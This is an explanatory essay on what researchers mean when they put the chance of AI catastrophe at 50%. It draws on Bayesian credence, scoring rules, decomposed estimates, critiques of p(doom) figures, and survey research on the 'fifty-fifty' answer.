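# What a stated fifty percent chance of AI catastrophe expresses

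## Who puts the chance at even odds, and what the number could mean

People who work on artificial intelligence often estimate the chance that it ends in catastrophe. The estimate is informally called p(doom), which *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) defines as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The guesses cover almost the whole scale. Scribner lists the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99% and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, at 10 to 25%, while Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some researchers say 50%, which is harder to interpret than the other figures because people also say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea.

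Geoffrey Irving is a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for studying the risks of advanced AI, and before that worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, a TIME essay dated 3 October, Irving (2026) put the odds at "about a 50% chance we all die" because of AI systems smarter than humans. He added that he was not claiming precision. He wanted to highlight that several basic debates about the future and safety of AI are still open, and he does not expect anyone to settle them until it is too late to change course.

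The first of those statements, taken alone, reports how strongly Irving holds a belief. The disclaimer about precision changes this only slightly, since a person can be at 50% and still accept 45% or 60%. His next statement is odder, because he says he is "instead" highlighting unresolved debates, and a writer can use a number for that purpose without having worked out any odds. A few lines later he again calls the figure an estimate, comparable to a coin flip, and in the same sentence says that the time to pause AI development is now. He also thinks that other recent warnings understate the danger. Irving thus attaches the same number to a belief, an admission that the experts have not settled the matter, and a call to action.

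### Credence, chance and the way of asking

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Suppose a board game has a six-sided die whose faces are each red or blue, and someone asks two players how likely it is to land on red. The first player has looked at the die and counted three red faces, so her credence is 0.5. Her uncertainty is aleatory, meaning that it comes from chance itself. She is unsure only of the roll, so looking at the die again wouldn't change her credence. The second player has never seen the die. He may also say 0.5, since he has no more reason to expect red than blue, but the die could have five red faces or none. Most of his uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge, and looking at the die would remove it. If he counted five red faces, his credence would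 rise to 5/6.

The players' answers then depend largely on how the question is asked. If the person asking accepts only a percentage, the second player has to turn "no idea" into a number, and 50 is an obvious candidate. If "can't say" is an allowed answer, or if the next question is "have you seen the die?", the two players will answer differently. The technical term for this is elicitation, which covers the wording of the question, the response scale and any follow-up questions.

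Irving's coin flip has the same double sense. A coin is the standard example of a known chance, but nobody knows the odds for superintelligent AI in that way. He says survival depends on what AI systems are able and motivated to do, and on what people do about them. People mostly don't know these things yet or haven't decided them, so the uncertainty is largely epistemic.

### Hinton's numbers since 2024

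Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and left Google in 2023 partly to warn about AI, has given more than one figure. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes his 2024 estimate that the risk of "the existential threat" is more than 50%. In the same remarks, Hinton explained that he seldom says this publicly because other people think the risk is lower, and that he gets 10 to 20% when he takes into account the opinions of everybody he knows. The lower figure is his own judgement adjusted towards his colleagues', an informal way of pooling several people's probabilities.

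He repeats the lower figure. On CBS in 2025, he gave "sort of 10% to 20%" for AI taking over and called it a "wild guess", as Nolan reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. He thought pretty much all the experts could agree only that the chance was very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%. Scribner quotes him telling CNN in August 2026 that anybody who estimates such probabilities is only reporting a gut feeling.

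Hinton was on the BBC the following month, just after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that Hinton found 10% "not unreasonable" and then said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. A fuller account on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), reports that he added that 1% would be a foolish thing to say. So Hinton does not know the number, but he is fairly sure that some estimates, such as 1%, are too low.

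Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dismissed the 10 to 20% figure as "not grounded on science". In October, according to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said nobody would get on a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison still depends on the number, because people board buses every day at much smaller risks. It therefore persuades only someone who accepts that 10% is roughly right.

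The 10 to 20% figure also came to describe a different event. On CBS, it was the chance that AI takes control. In Constantin's report, it is the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades, which excludes a takeover that leaves people alive.

### One number, several questions

Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Harford contrasts this with the standard that the psychologist Philip Tetlock brought to forecasting research, which is to tie each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline. Statements of even odds about AI often lack one or both.

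Two more people who put the chance at about even were describing different outcomes. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a widely used method of training AI models on human feedback and later led safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute, gave a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals run things on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would have as little success as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon after, but his definition does not require that. In 2024 Emad Mostaque, founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, put the chance of AI systems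 wiping everyone out at 50%, and called it a coin toss over "an undefined time period".

| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving, 2026 | about 50% | everyone dies | no date for the deaths; actions over the next 2 to 10 years decide | none stated |
| Christiano, 2026 | "something like a coin flip" | AI takeover, with or without mass death | 3 years | AI development continues as fast as possible |
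| Mostaque, 2024 | 50% | AI wipes everyone out | none | "especially" on the present approach |
| Hinton, 2024 | more than 50% | "the existential threat" | none stated | none stated |
| Christiano, 2023 | 46% | humanity irreversibly messes up its future | 10 years after AI makes human labour obsolete | none stated |

A figure can change a lot depending only on how severe an outcome it covers. The 46% in the last row comes from a list Christiano published in 2023, which also gave 22% for an AI takeover, 20% for most humans dying within the ten years from any cause, and 11% for most humans dying because of a takeover. Someone quoting "Christiano's p(doom)" that year could accurately have used any of the four.

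Deadlines matter just as much. If the risk is the same every year, even odds over three years means a risk of about 21% a year, while a risk of 1% a year takes 69 years to reach even odds. Without a deadline, any constant yearly risk eventually accumulates to more than 50%, so Mostaque's even odds are compatible with a much calmer view of the next decade than Christiano's. The deadline also matters in a more sceptical forecast from Tetlock's current project, in which AI systems do the forecasting. Harford reports its estimate of the chance that AI kills around a billion people as under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

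Christiano gives a lower figure for a shorter period. A few days after the lectures, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of takeover over the next year looked more like 10% than 1% (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). A steady 10% a year would add up to only 27% over three years. The two estimates are compatible because he told the Toronto audience that much of the risk lies further out, and because the coin flip assumes development at full speed. He told Patel that in that case even the one-year risk would be significantly above 10%.

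That assumption is the third thing that varies, and listeners miss it easily. A probability can be conditional, meaning that it holds only if something else happens, or it can be an overall figure that already allows for the different ways the world might respond. Take two researchers who both say 50% overall. One thinks that the odds are 50% whatever governments do. The other puts catastrophe at 90% if the AI companies race ahead and 10% if the world slows them down, and thinks each course equally likely:

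0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

The two gave the same answer but disagree about nearly everything a government would want to know. In a footnote, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* objects to single p(doom) figures for this reason. Some people give high figures because they think the world mostly cannot prevent a catastrophe, and others because they think it can but won't. The paper warns that if listeners mistake the second group for the first, the high numbers could help bring about a preventable disaster.

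Christiano's 50% is one term in such a sum. He hopes the overall risk is lower because he hopes governments will slow development, but he still called it exceptionally high. People tend to drop such qualifications when they repeat an estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, kept the condition in his opening summary but gave the 50% as the chance that "things end disastrously", omitting the three-year limit and the definition of takeover. According to the line under the headline of Wells's article, AI will "probably" kill most of us. Christiano did say that an AI accident was the most likely way for most people in the room to die, but the most likely of many causes can still have a probability below 50%.

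### Four readings of the same answer

Even when the outcome, deadline and conditions are clear, a researcher who answers 50% could be expressing at least four things. These can overlap, since a person can sincerely hold a belief and also choose when and how to state it to alarm people.

- The number may report a degree of belief. The researcher has weighed the arguments, finds catastrophe about as likely as not, and would plan or bet accordingly. Hinton seems to be speaking this way when he separates what he "actually" thinks from the figure he usually gives.

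- It may be a phrase for not knowing. Like the player who has never seen the die, the researcher has no estimate to report, and "fifty-fifty" is how "I don't know" comes out when somebody insists on a percentage.

- Or the researcher has a wide range in mind and compresses it into one figure, perhaps the middle, because the question has room for only one. Jan Leike, who co-leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave the range itself when he had the chance: in 2023 an interviewer offered "more than 10 percent and less than 90 percent", and Leike said he would probably give the same. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, answered a similar question in 2011 with "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and doubted that anybody had a good estimate.

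- The number may be a message, which the speaker chooses for its effect on an audience. The effect need not be alarm, and the number need not be higher than the speaker's real view. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote in a post that 凤凰网 reported that many executives and senior researchers word things carefully in the media in order to sound reasonable, while in private he hears the same people express fear.

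## Fifty percent as a real degree of belief

If Irving's 50% measures how strongly he believes something, some fact about him must make it 50 and not 35 or 70. Subjective Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, look for this fact in the person's choices. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the idea in the 1920s and 1930s. It can apply even to an event with no series of similar past events, such as AI killing everyone, because the person only has to be able to choose between bets on it.

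### Comparing a forecast with an urn

The simplest version uses a reference lottery, a random draw with known odds. Christiano forecasts about a 50% chance of an AI takeover within three years if development continues as fast as possible. Suppose someone who agrees with him has to choose between two tickets. Each would pay her $1,000 in three years, the AI ticket if AI systems have taken over and the urn ticket if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. Both tickets are void if governments slow AI development.

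Suppose someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 50% can choose between two tickets. One pays $1,000 if the catastrophe happens, and the other pays $1,000 if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 is red. If 10 of the balls are red, she'd rather have the AI ticket, and if 90 are red, she'd rather have the urn ticket. She has no preference when 50 are red, and the share of red balls at that point is her credence. The comparison assumes that she values $1,000 equally whether or not AI has taken over, which is doubtful for a takeover and false for extinction.

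Her credence also determines what she should pay for a ticket. At 50%, a fair price for the AI ticket is $500. Suppose she would also pay $700 for a ticket that pays $1,000 if AI does *not* take over. Somebody could sell her both for $1,200, and she would get back only $1,000 whatever happened. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. She can avoid this one only if her two prices add up to $1,000, just as the probabilities of a claim and its opposite add up to 1.

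The Dutch book argument requires only that probabilities be consistent. It rules out 50% for a takeover together with 70% for no takeover, but it allows 1% and 99%, or 99% and 1%. Some people also doubt that it applies as widely as Bayesians suppose. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, an online essay, argues that no theorem Yudkowsky relies on fully covers a situation as complicated as Einstein's when he was weighing physical theories, and that these theorems often allow non-Bayesian reasoning. So the tickets explain what it means to be at 50% about a one-off event, but they give no reason to think that 50% is right.

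### Why an honest report scores best

A listener also wants to know whether the speaker has any incentive to say something other than what she believes. Forecasters deal with this by scoring. Under the Brier score, they write down 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtract the reported probability, and square the difference. Lower is better. If a forecaster's credence is *p* and she reports *r*, the penalty she should expect is

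p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on what she reports, and the term before it is zero only when *r* equals *p*. She therefore does best by reporting what she believes. Someone who believes the chance is 50% expects a penalty of 0.25 if she says so. If she says 90% to sound alarming, or 10% to sound reasonable, she expects a penalty of 0.41.

Under the Brier score, a report of 50% receives a penalty of exactly 0.25 whether or not the event happens, while every other report receives a larger penalty in one of the two cases. So a person with no opinion who wants to limit her worst result will also report 50%. The Brier score gives people a reason not to exaggerate, but on a single question it gives her the same penalty as someone whose considered estimate is 50%.

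### When nobody can collect

In Irving's forecast, the catastrophe is that everyone dies. A ticket that pays $1,000 after everyone is dead is worthless, however likely that outcome is. Even someone 99% confident of it would prefer a ticket that pays if the only red ball in an urn is drawn, so we couldn't infer her credence from her choice.

The obvious repair is to pay the pessimist first. A sceptic gives her $100 today, and she returns $200 in three years if people are still alive. Ignoring interest, she breaks even when

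100 = 200 × (1 − p)

which gives *p* = 0.5. This looks like an ideal test of whether someone really believes in even odds, but a bank loan has the same structure. If she borrows $100 at 5% a year, she owes about $116 after three years, and she owes nothing in practice if everyone is dead. The loan is cheaper than the bet in every future where she has to repay, so she should turn the bet down even at 99%. The sceptic, for his part, has to worry that somebody who expects the world to end will have spent the money.

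Scoring forecasts has the same problem. If forecasters are scored only in futures where somebody is alive to score them, a forecaster who believes the probability of catastrophe is p and reports r expects a penalty of (1 − p)r². Her best report is then zero, whatever she believes. Researchers have tried rewarding people for predicting each other's forecasts, which doesn't require knowing the outcome, but this gives a forecaster a reason to report what she thinks the others will say.

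A thought experiment avoids the problem by making survival the stake. Suppose Irving could replace the whole risk from AI with one draw from the urn. If the ball is red, everyone dies. Otherwise everyone lives, and AI does as much good as it would have done anyway. If he believes the risk is 50%, he should accept the swap when the urn holds 40 red balls and refuse it when the urn holds 60. Someone who believes the risk is 1% would be appalled by a swap with 40 red balls. Nobody can offer the swap, so an observer has to trust what people say they would do. Still, a researcher who says 50% but is horrified by the urn with 40 red balls probably has a lower credence than she stated.

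### Two coins at fifty percent

On the Bayesian view, 50% can be the right credence even for someone who is ignorant about the question, and their ignorance affects how easily new evidence changes it. This answers the common complaint that 50% only means ignorance.

A person has two coins. She knows that one is fair, but the other could have any bias. She treats every possible value of the second coin's chance of heads, *θ*, from 0 to 1, as equally likely (a uniform prior). Her credence that its first toss will land heads is the average of *θ*, which is 1/2. So she values a bet on heads equally for the first toss of either coin, if the payout is the same.

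Now both coins land heads ten times in a row. The fair coin is still at 50%, because she knew its bias all along and the tosses taught her nothing. With the mystery coin, a bias of *θ* had a *θ*¹⁰ chance of producing ten heads, so she gives each bias weight in proportion to *θ*¹⁰ and takes the average again:

∫θ¹¹ dθ ÷ ∫θ¹⁰ dθ = (1/12) ÷ (1/11) = 11/12

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Her credence has gone from 50% to about 92%.

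This contrast is complete only if "known to be fair" means certain to be fair. The table's middle row is for someone who is 99% sure that the coin is fair and thinks that otherwise it could have any bias.

| Coin | Before any toss | After 1 head | After 3 heads | After 10 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 99% sure to be fair | 50% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 70% |
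| Any bias equally likely | 50% | 67% | 80% | 92% |

The rows differ in resilience, meaning how little a credence would move if relevant new evidence came in. The philosopher Brian Skyrms wrote about resilience in the 1970s. The blogger Scott Alexander makes much the same argument in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), and adds a third case in which somebody has secretly labelled the outcomes of some event, perhaps a roulette spin or an election, heads and tails. He says all three cases get 50% because the number represents the balance between outcomes, not how much anybody knows. People already talk this way without numbers. Alexander would answer "no" if asked whether vaccines cause autism, based on dozens of excellent studies, and also "no" if asked whether drinking monkey blood does, because nobody has ever suggested it.

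A listener can't tell from "50%" alone how much knowledge is behind it. In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (2020), Gregory Lewis proposed that speakers should volunteer this. Uncertain people tend to make their estimates vaguer, turning 0.37 into "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely". Lewis objects that this loses information and still doesn't tell the listener how uncertain they are. He would keep the 0.37 and add, for example, that an hour's thought would probably move it up or down by a factor of two. A researcher could similarly say "50%, but after a month of reading I'd expect to move by about 20 points". This is more useful than "somewhere between 30% and 70%", which could describe her own indecision, the spread among her colleagues or where she expects to end up.

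But she shouldn't expect her credence to rise or fall on average. Before the mystery coin's first toss, there is a 50% chance that her credence will rise to 2/3 and a 50% chance that it will fall to 1/3, so the average is still 1/2. If a researcher says 50% today and expects next year's findings to raise her estimate on average, her estimate should already be higher.

Resilience also depends on which evidence the person giving the estimate has in mind. Irving expects the main debates to stay open until it is too late, so his 50% might hardly move before the outcome is decided, even if better knowledge would in principle move it a long way. In 2023, Christiano said that he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything, and told readers to treat his figures as having "0.5 significant figures". Some of that variation is error in judging his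 own belief, which more evidence about AI wouldn't necessarily reduce.

### Getting to fifty percent from parts

A considered estimate should have reasons behind it, and one way to show them is to split the question up. Christiano's 2023 figure of 46% for humanity irreversibly messing up its future was a sum of outcomes that exclude each other:

- 15% that AI systems built by humans take over
- 7% that those systems don't, but that smarter AI which they go on to build does
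- 9% that most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war, around the time powerful AI arrives
- 15% that humanity ruins its prospects in some other way, for example by creating a permanent dystopia or "driving ourselves crazy"

Takeover makes up less than half of the total. A reader who doesn't count the last item as an AI catastrophe can subtract it and get 31%. Christiano said that these were best guesses, not the output of a calibrated model, but readers can still disagree with a particular item on the list. The estimates also depended on what people do. He would have raised the first item from 15% to about 50% if nobody tried to avoid a takeover.

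*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) multiplies probabilities, whereas Christiano adds them. The paper describes four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals could keep it from destroying people, or people could reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the chance of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure, each assuming that the earlier ones have failed.

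They work through several imaginary people. One gives scientific barriers a 5% chance of success, a ban 30%, safe goals 20% and oversight 10%:

0.95 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.4788

This person ends up at about 48% without putting even odds on anything. If AI progress convinces her that there are no scientific barriers, the 0.95 becomes 1 and her total rises to 50.4%. Her definition of "doom", which differs from Irving's and Christiano's, includes humans losing the ability to control their own lives and covers a few thousand years.

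The product varies widely with its inputs. Someone who gives each safeguard a 10% chance of working gets 66%, and someone who gives each a 90% chance gets one in ten thousand. The paper also describes a hesitant pessimist who gives each safeguard a chance between 5% and 25%, and reports a product of roughly 24% to 81%. The lower figure looks like an error, since 0.75⁴ is about 32%, but the range is wide either way.

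If all four safeguards are equally likely to work, a 50% chance of destruction requires each to have about a 16% chance of working. Someone who has no idea about any of them and answers "fifty-fifty" four times gets a 6.25% chance of destruction. If the philosophers had instead said that survival needs four separate things to go right, the same four answers would have given 93.75%. This dependence on how the question is divided is a well-known difficulty with spreading belief evenly over unknown possibilities. A person who reaches 50% by combining estimates for the four safeguards must therefore have had opinions about them.

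The arithmetic can't show whether the opinions behind it are sound. Cappelen and colleagues think that the problems facing each safeguard make 90% confidence in all four unreasonable, and that the risk is at least 5%. In the same journal, Rory Svarc questioned whether their arguments rule out such high confidence. Cappelen and colleagues answered, among other things, that humans may be unable to deter AI systems far more powerful than themselves, and that a few thousand years leaves a lot of time for something to go wrong. Breaking up the estimate shows critics which inputs they can challenge, and a total of 50% is only as well supported as the weakest important one.

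### Are the numbers worth anything?

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the best-known criticism of these estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways, and that none works here.

One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. Car insurers look at accidents among similar drivers, and their estimate might vary by only 20% or so depending on which drivers they choose. For extinction by AI, people have tried to use animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another way is to derive the odds from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands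 of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, but nobody has a comparable model of technology and politics. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and in a large 2022 forecasting tournament, judgements about extinction by AI differed by a factor of at least 100.

A forecaster could still ask for trust on the basis of a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly reply that skill at calling elections wouldn't make anyone believe the same person's forecast that aliens will land within a year, and that records are nearly useless for detecting exaggerated small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never forecasts below 1%. Showing reliably that the second is worse would take around a hundred million forecasts under a logarithmic score and around a trillion under the Brier score.

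The calculation about small risks is a good objection to a stated 1% when the truth might be one in a million, but it is a weak objection to 50%. A forecaster who regularly gave 50% to things that happen 1% of the time would get an extra Brier penalty of about 0.24 per question, and people would notice within a few dozen questions. The point about aliens and elections does apply to Irving, because a record on other subjects wouldn't show how good he is at this one.

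The lack of a reference class is also a matter of degree, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say. Freitas Groff (2023) collected several sets of events that an AI takeover or extinction might belong to, and used them to estimate starting probabilities. By those estimates, AI's expected share of control over the world was far larger than the chance of human extinction. He called the exercise rough and said it required many subjective judgements. So forecasters can find reference classes, but choosing among them takes the same kind of judgement that the classes were supposed to replace.

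Alexander wrote his defence before this essay appeared, against people who think that probabilities for events like a Mars landing are made up. He argues that everyone accepts statements such as "humans probably won't land on Mars before 2050", and that a space agency would want to know whether "unlikely" means 5% or 25%. If numbers were banned, people would still make the same judgements, but they would be harder to understand. He also points to Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. When the team puts the chance of an impeachment at 17%, the figure is close to other good forecasters' estimates and changes sensibly with the news, and things the team calls 17% likely happen about 17% of the time. If somebody refuses to call this a probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in exactly the same way. He puts the chance that AI destroys all humans before 2100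 at 20%.

The argument works for impeachments because people can check those properties. Forecasts of AI catastrophe lack most of them. Experts don't converge on a number, and there is no set of past AI catastrophes to compare with the forecasts. Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly, but still thinks a number is the best way to express a lightly held opinion. He is right that a number like 50% has a clear meaning in this case, but the success of forecasters elsewhere is only weak evidence that the number is accurate.

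The two sides are closer than the later exchanges suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor say that they "largely agree" with Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving probabilities to unique events. They don't mind such forecasts as an academic activity or as an aid to private decisions. They object to governments restricting people's freedom based on numbers that nobody can justify to those people. *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of the AI risk podcast Doom Debates, accused them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, but this mostly answers a claim they hadn't made. Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, came closer to the actual dispute in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, arguing that probabilities for unique and long-range events are useful in general and can be for policy too.

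Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. As a reader pointed out under the essay, they can't be confident of this if forecasts in the area are as unreliable as they say. Governments that don't use anyone's estimate still have to judge which policy is safer from the same thin evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case for demanding reasons along with a 50% estimate, but a much weaker one for acting as though the risk were small.

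Two years later, Shendruk (2026) put the objection more bluntly in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, a response to Hubinger's post. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says that a famous expert's number has only the expert's reputation behind it. The second complaint is a fair warning against taking a bare 50% for a measurement. But a hunch is a degree of belief, and a person can compare it with a draw from an urn. Calling the number a hunch casts doubt on its accuracy but leaves open whether the speaker means it.

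Alexander says that someone with "zero knowledge" about whether AI could destroy the world should be at 50%. Increments' *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* (2024), a podcast episode that answers all five of his arguments, objects to this use of 50%. The claim is awkward because anyone can divide the future into three possibilities instead of two. However, Alexander adds that nobody has zero knowledge. People know that most technologies don't destroy the world and that the world has lasted a very long time, so they should start well below 50% and raise their estimate in response to the arguments about AI.

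A person who starts with a 1% chance of catastrophe has odds of 1 to 99, so to reach even odds she needs evidence that is 99 times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. From 10%, she needs a factor of 9. Her starting point is open to dispute, because "new technologies" is itself a choice of reference class, and someone who thinks first of what humans did to less capable species will start higher. Either way, a researcher who sincerely believes in even odds should be able to say roughly where she started and what moved her.

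## Fifty percent as a phrase for not knowing

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin, who have studied answers of "50" since the 1990s, think that many people who give them never had a number in mind. In everyday speech "fifty-fifty" often means "it could go either way" or "I have no idea", and they think that survey respondents who mean this write "50". Their evidence comes mostly from questions about death and illness, where researchers can often compare the answers with what happens.

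A 1997 survey of American teenagers shows how much these answers can distort an average. The National Longitudinal Study of Youth asked 15- and 16-year-olds for the percent chance that they would die in the next year from any cause. Fischhoff, in *Assessing Adolescent Decision-Making Competence*, reports that the mean answer among 3,165 of them was 18.7%, and that about 0.1% of them died. The median answer was 10%, which was already far too high, but a large number of 50s pulled the mean up further. If one teenager in five had written 50 and the rest had averaged 10, for example, the mean would have been

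0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 18

The same teenagers handled most other questions sensibly. On average they gave themselves a 94.5% chance of having a high school diploma by age 20, and 92% of them got one. But most gave the same probability for dying within a year as for dying before they turned 20, which was about four and a half years away on average. Of those who gave two different figures, a third thought death less likely over the longer period, which is impossible. Fischhoff suggests that some of the teenagers who wrote 50 had no idea whether they would survive, or preferred not to think about the question. Elsewhere in the paper he describes this use of 50 as "a vague, non-zero value", which is slightly different, because a person who means that has at least ruled out zero.

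### The blip depends on the response scale

Researchers call an excess of answers at exactly 50 the fifty-fifty blip. It is easiest to see when the event is unlikely, because the number of answers should then fall steadily towards the high end of the scale. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, noticed the blip in several surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and ran two studies to find its source. It appeared when respondents had to come up with a number themselves and vanished when they were given a scale that listed explicit options. Changing the answer format presumably doesn't change what anyone believes about the risk, so the format must have produced the extra 50s.

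In a later experiment, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, found a similar effect in a nationally representative Dutch sample. They asked people for their chances of dying, catching the flu and having other health problems. Each person was randomly assigned to write a number, mark a line from 0% to 100%, or mark a line on which a magnifier appeared after a click. Both lines reduced the number of 50s, especially among people who were bad with numbers, but they also reduced the number of 0s and 100s. Asking people to write a number thus seems to encourage several kinds of easy answer, and some of the 50s that disappeared may have been careless estimates rather than ways of saying "I don't know".

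### Who says fifty, and about what

Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, studied what makes the blip at 50 larger or smaller, using a large sample of adolescents and adults. People said 50 less often when asked what percentage of a population a risk would affect than when asked about the same risk to an individual. Children said 50 more often than adults did. The answer was also more common among less educated adults and people with low numeracy, meaning little skill with basic calculations and percentages. People also said 50 more often for events they felt they had little control over.

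These patterns are only indirect evidence of what people meant by 50%. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked respondents directly. Their 1,020 participants judged the probability that they would live, or die, in the next ten years, and then said whether they had given a good estimate or didn't know the chances. People who answered 50% were more likely to say they didn't know than people who gave other numbers. Less educated and less numerate people answered 50% more often because they more often didn't know the chances.

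The answers that people explained as "don't know" contained less information than other answers. Older and sicker people are more likely to die within ten years, so a well-founded answer should vary with age and health, but the "don't know" answers were less closely related to age, diseases and visits to specialists. A Bayesian could object that someone can have a real credence without knowing the chances, as with the first toss of the mystery coin. But if that were all "don't know" meant here, these answers might have contained as much information as anyone else's. The pattern held for "don't know" answers in general, not only those at 50%. A person can also write 20 or 80 without knowing, so a number other than 50 doesn't guarantee an estimate either.

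### How a phrase becomes a number

The proposed explanation starts with how people think about different kinds of uncertainty. *Variants of uncertainty influence extremity of probability judgments* compares Allie, who is waiting for a bingo number, with Ellie, who is forming an opinion about a crime. Allie can imagine similar draws turning out differently, so it is natural for her to think in proportions. Ellie's uncertainty is epistemic. She asks herself how good her evidence is and what she is missing, and neither question gives her a percentage.

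In the first two experiments in *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?*, participants more often used words for epistemic uncertainty and numbers for uncertainty about how outcomes are distributed. The difference was much smaller in a third experiment, which held the precision of the uncertainty constant. So people may use words mainly when uncertainty is vague, as epistemic uncertainty often is.

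Suppose researchers ask a woman in a survey to give the chance, from 0 to 100, that she will die in the next ten years. She considers what she knows about her health, finds nothing that settles the matter, and thinks "who knows, it's fifty-fifty". Her phrase already contains a number, so she writes 50 without considering whether 20 or 35 would be better, and the researchers record a probability of 0.5.

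Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, describe this as the phrase intruding on the answer, and propose ways to redistribute the excess 50s in existing data. On their account, a numeric scale works because it makes people less likely to think in phrases. The woman sees 5, 10 and 20 printed beside 50 and has to choose among them.

The explanation also fits the finding about populations. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) describe how the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished between treating a probability as the tendency of one particular event to happen and treating the event as one of many similar cases. The question "What percentage of women your age will die in the next ten years?" encourages a woman to think about many cases. She could still answer "Who knows?", but "fifty-fifty" sounds strange because it would mean that half of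 them will die.

### Rounding and real belief

Someone can also write 50 because she rounds. If she believes the chance is 47% and prefers multiples of ten, she'll say 50, but she'll also turn 38% into 40 and 61% into 60. This produces clusters of answers at all the multiples of ten, so it can't explain why the cluster at 50 is larger than those on either side. Coarser rounding could, since a person who only ever says 0, 50 or 100 will use 50 for a wide range of beliefs. But even she needs a belief of at least 25% to round to 50, so a teenager who thinks he has a 1% chance of dying this year can't get there by rounding.

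Economists get both kinds of 50 when they ask households about the stock market. Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, discusses a paper in which Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski treated an answer of 50 as anything between 40 and 60. Dominitz and Manski warned that this was questionable, because some respondents who answered 50 were rounding a probability and others meant that they didn't know. For someone with no idea, the interval would be 0 to 100.

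Someone who believes the chance is near one half, rather than saying "fifty-fifty" to mean "I don't know", should give about the same answer on an open question as on a printed scale, and a different answer if the event becomes clearly more or less likely. Most of the teenagers failed a test of this kind when they gave one figure for two very different periods. Checking that a person's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100% is less useful, because "fifty-fifty" always passes. A survey could set a harder test by asking separately for the chance that AI kills everyone, the chance that AI takes over but leaves people alive, and the chance that neither happens. Answering "fifty-fifty" to all three would give a total of 150%.

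### What people hear in "likely" and "unlikely"

The blip also appears when people have to put a number on somebody else's words. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, studied this with 1,202 adults in Canada and the United States. Participants first saw a list of the probability terms that NATO's intelligence analysts use. Most saw the full version, in which "unlikely" means 10 to 40% and "likely" means 60 to 90%. Participants then read about a fictional humanitarian crisis that threatened 1,000 displaced civilians and a senior analyst's forecast of whether half of them would survive (or, for other participants, die).

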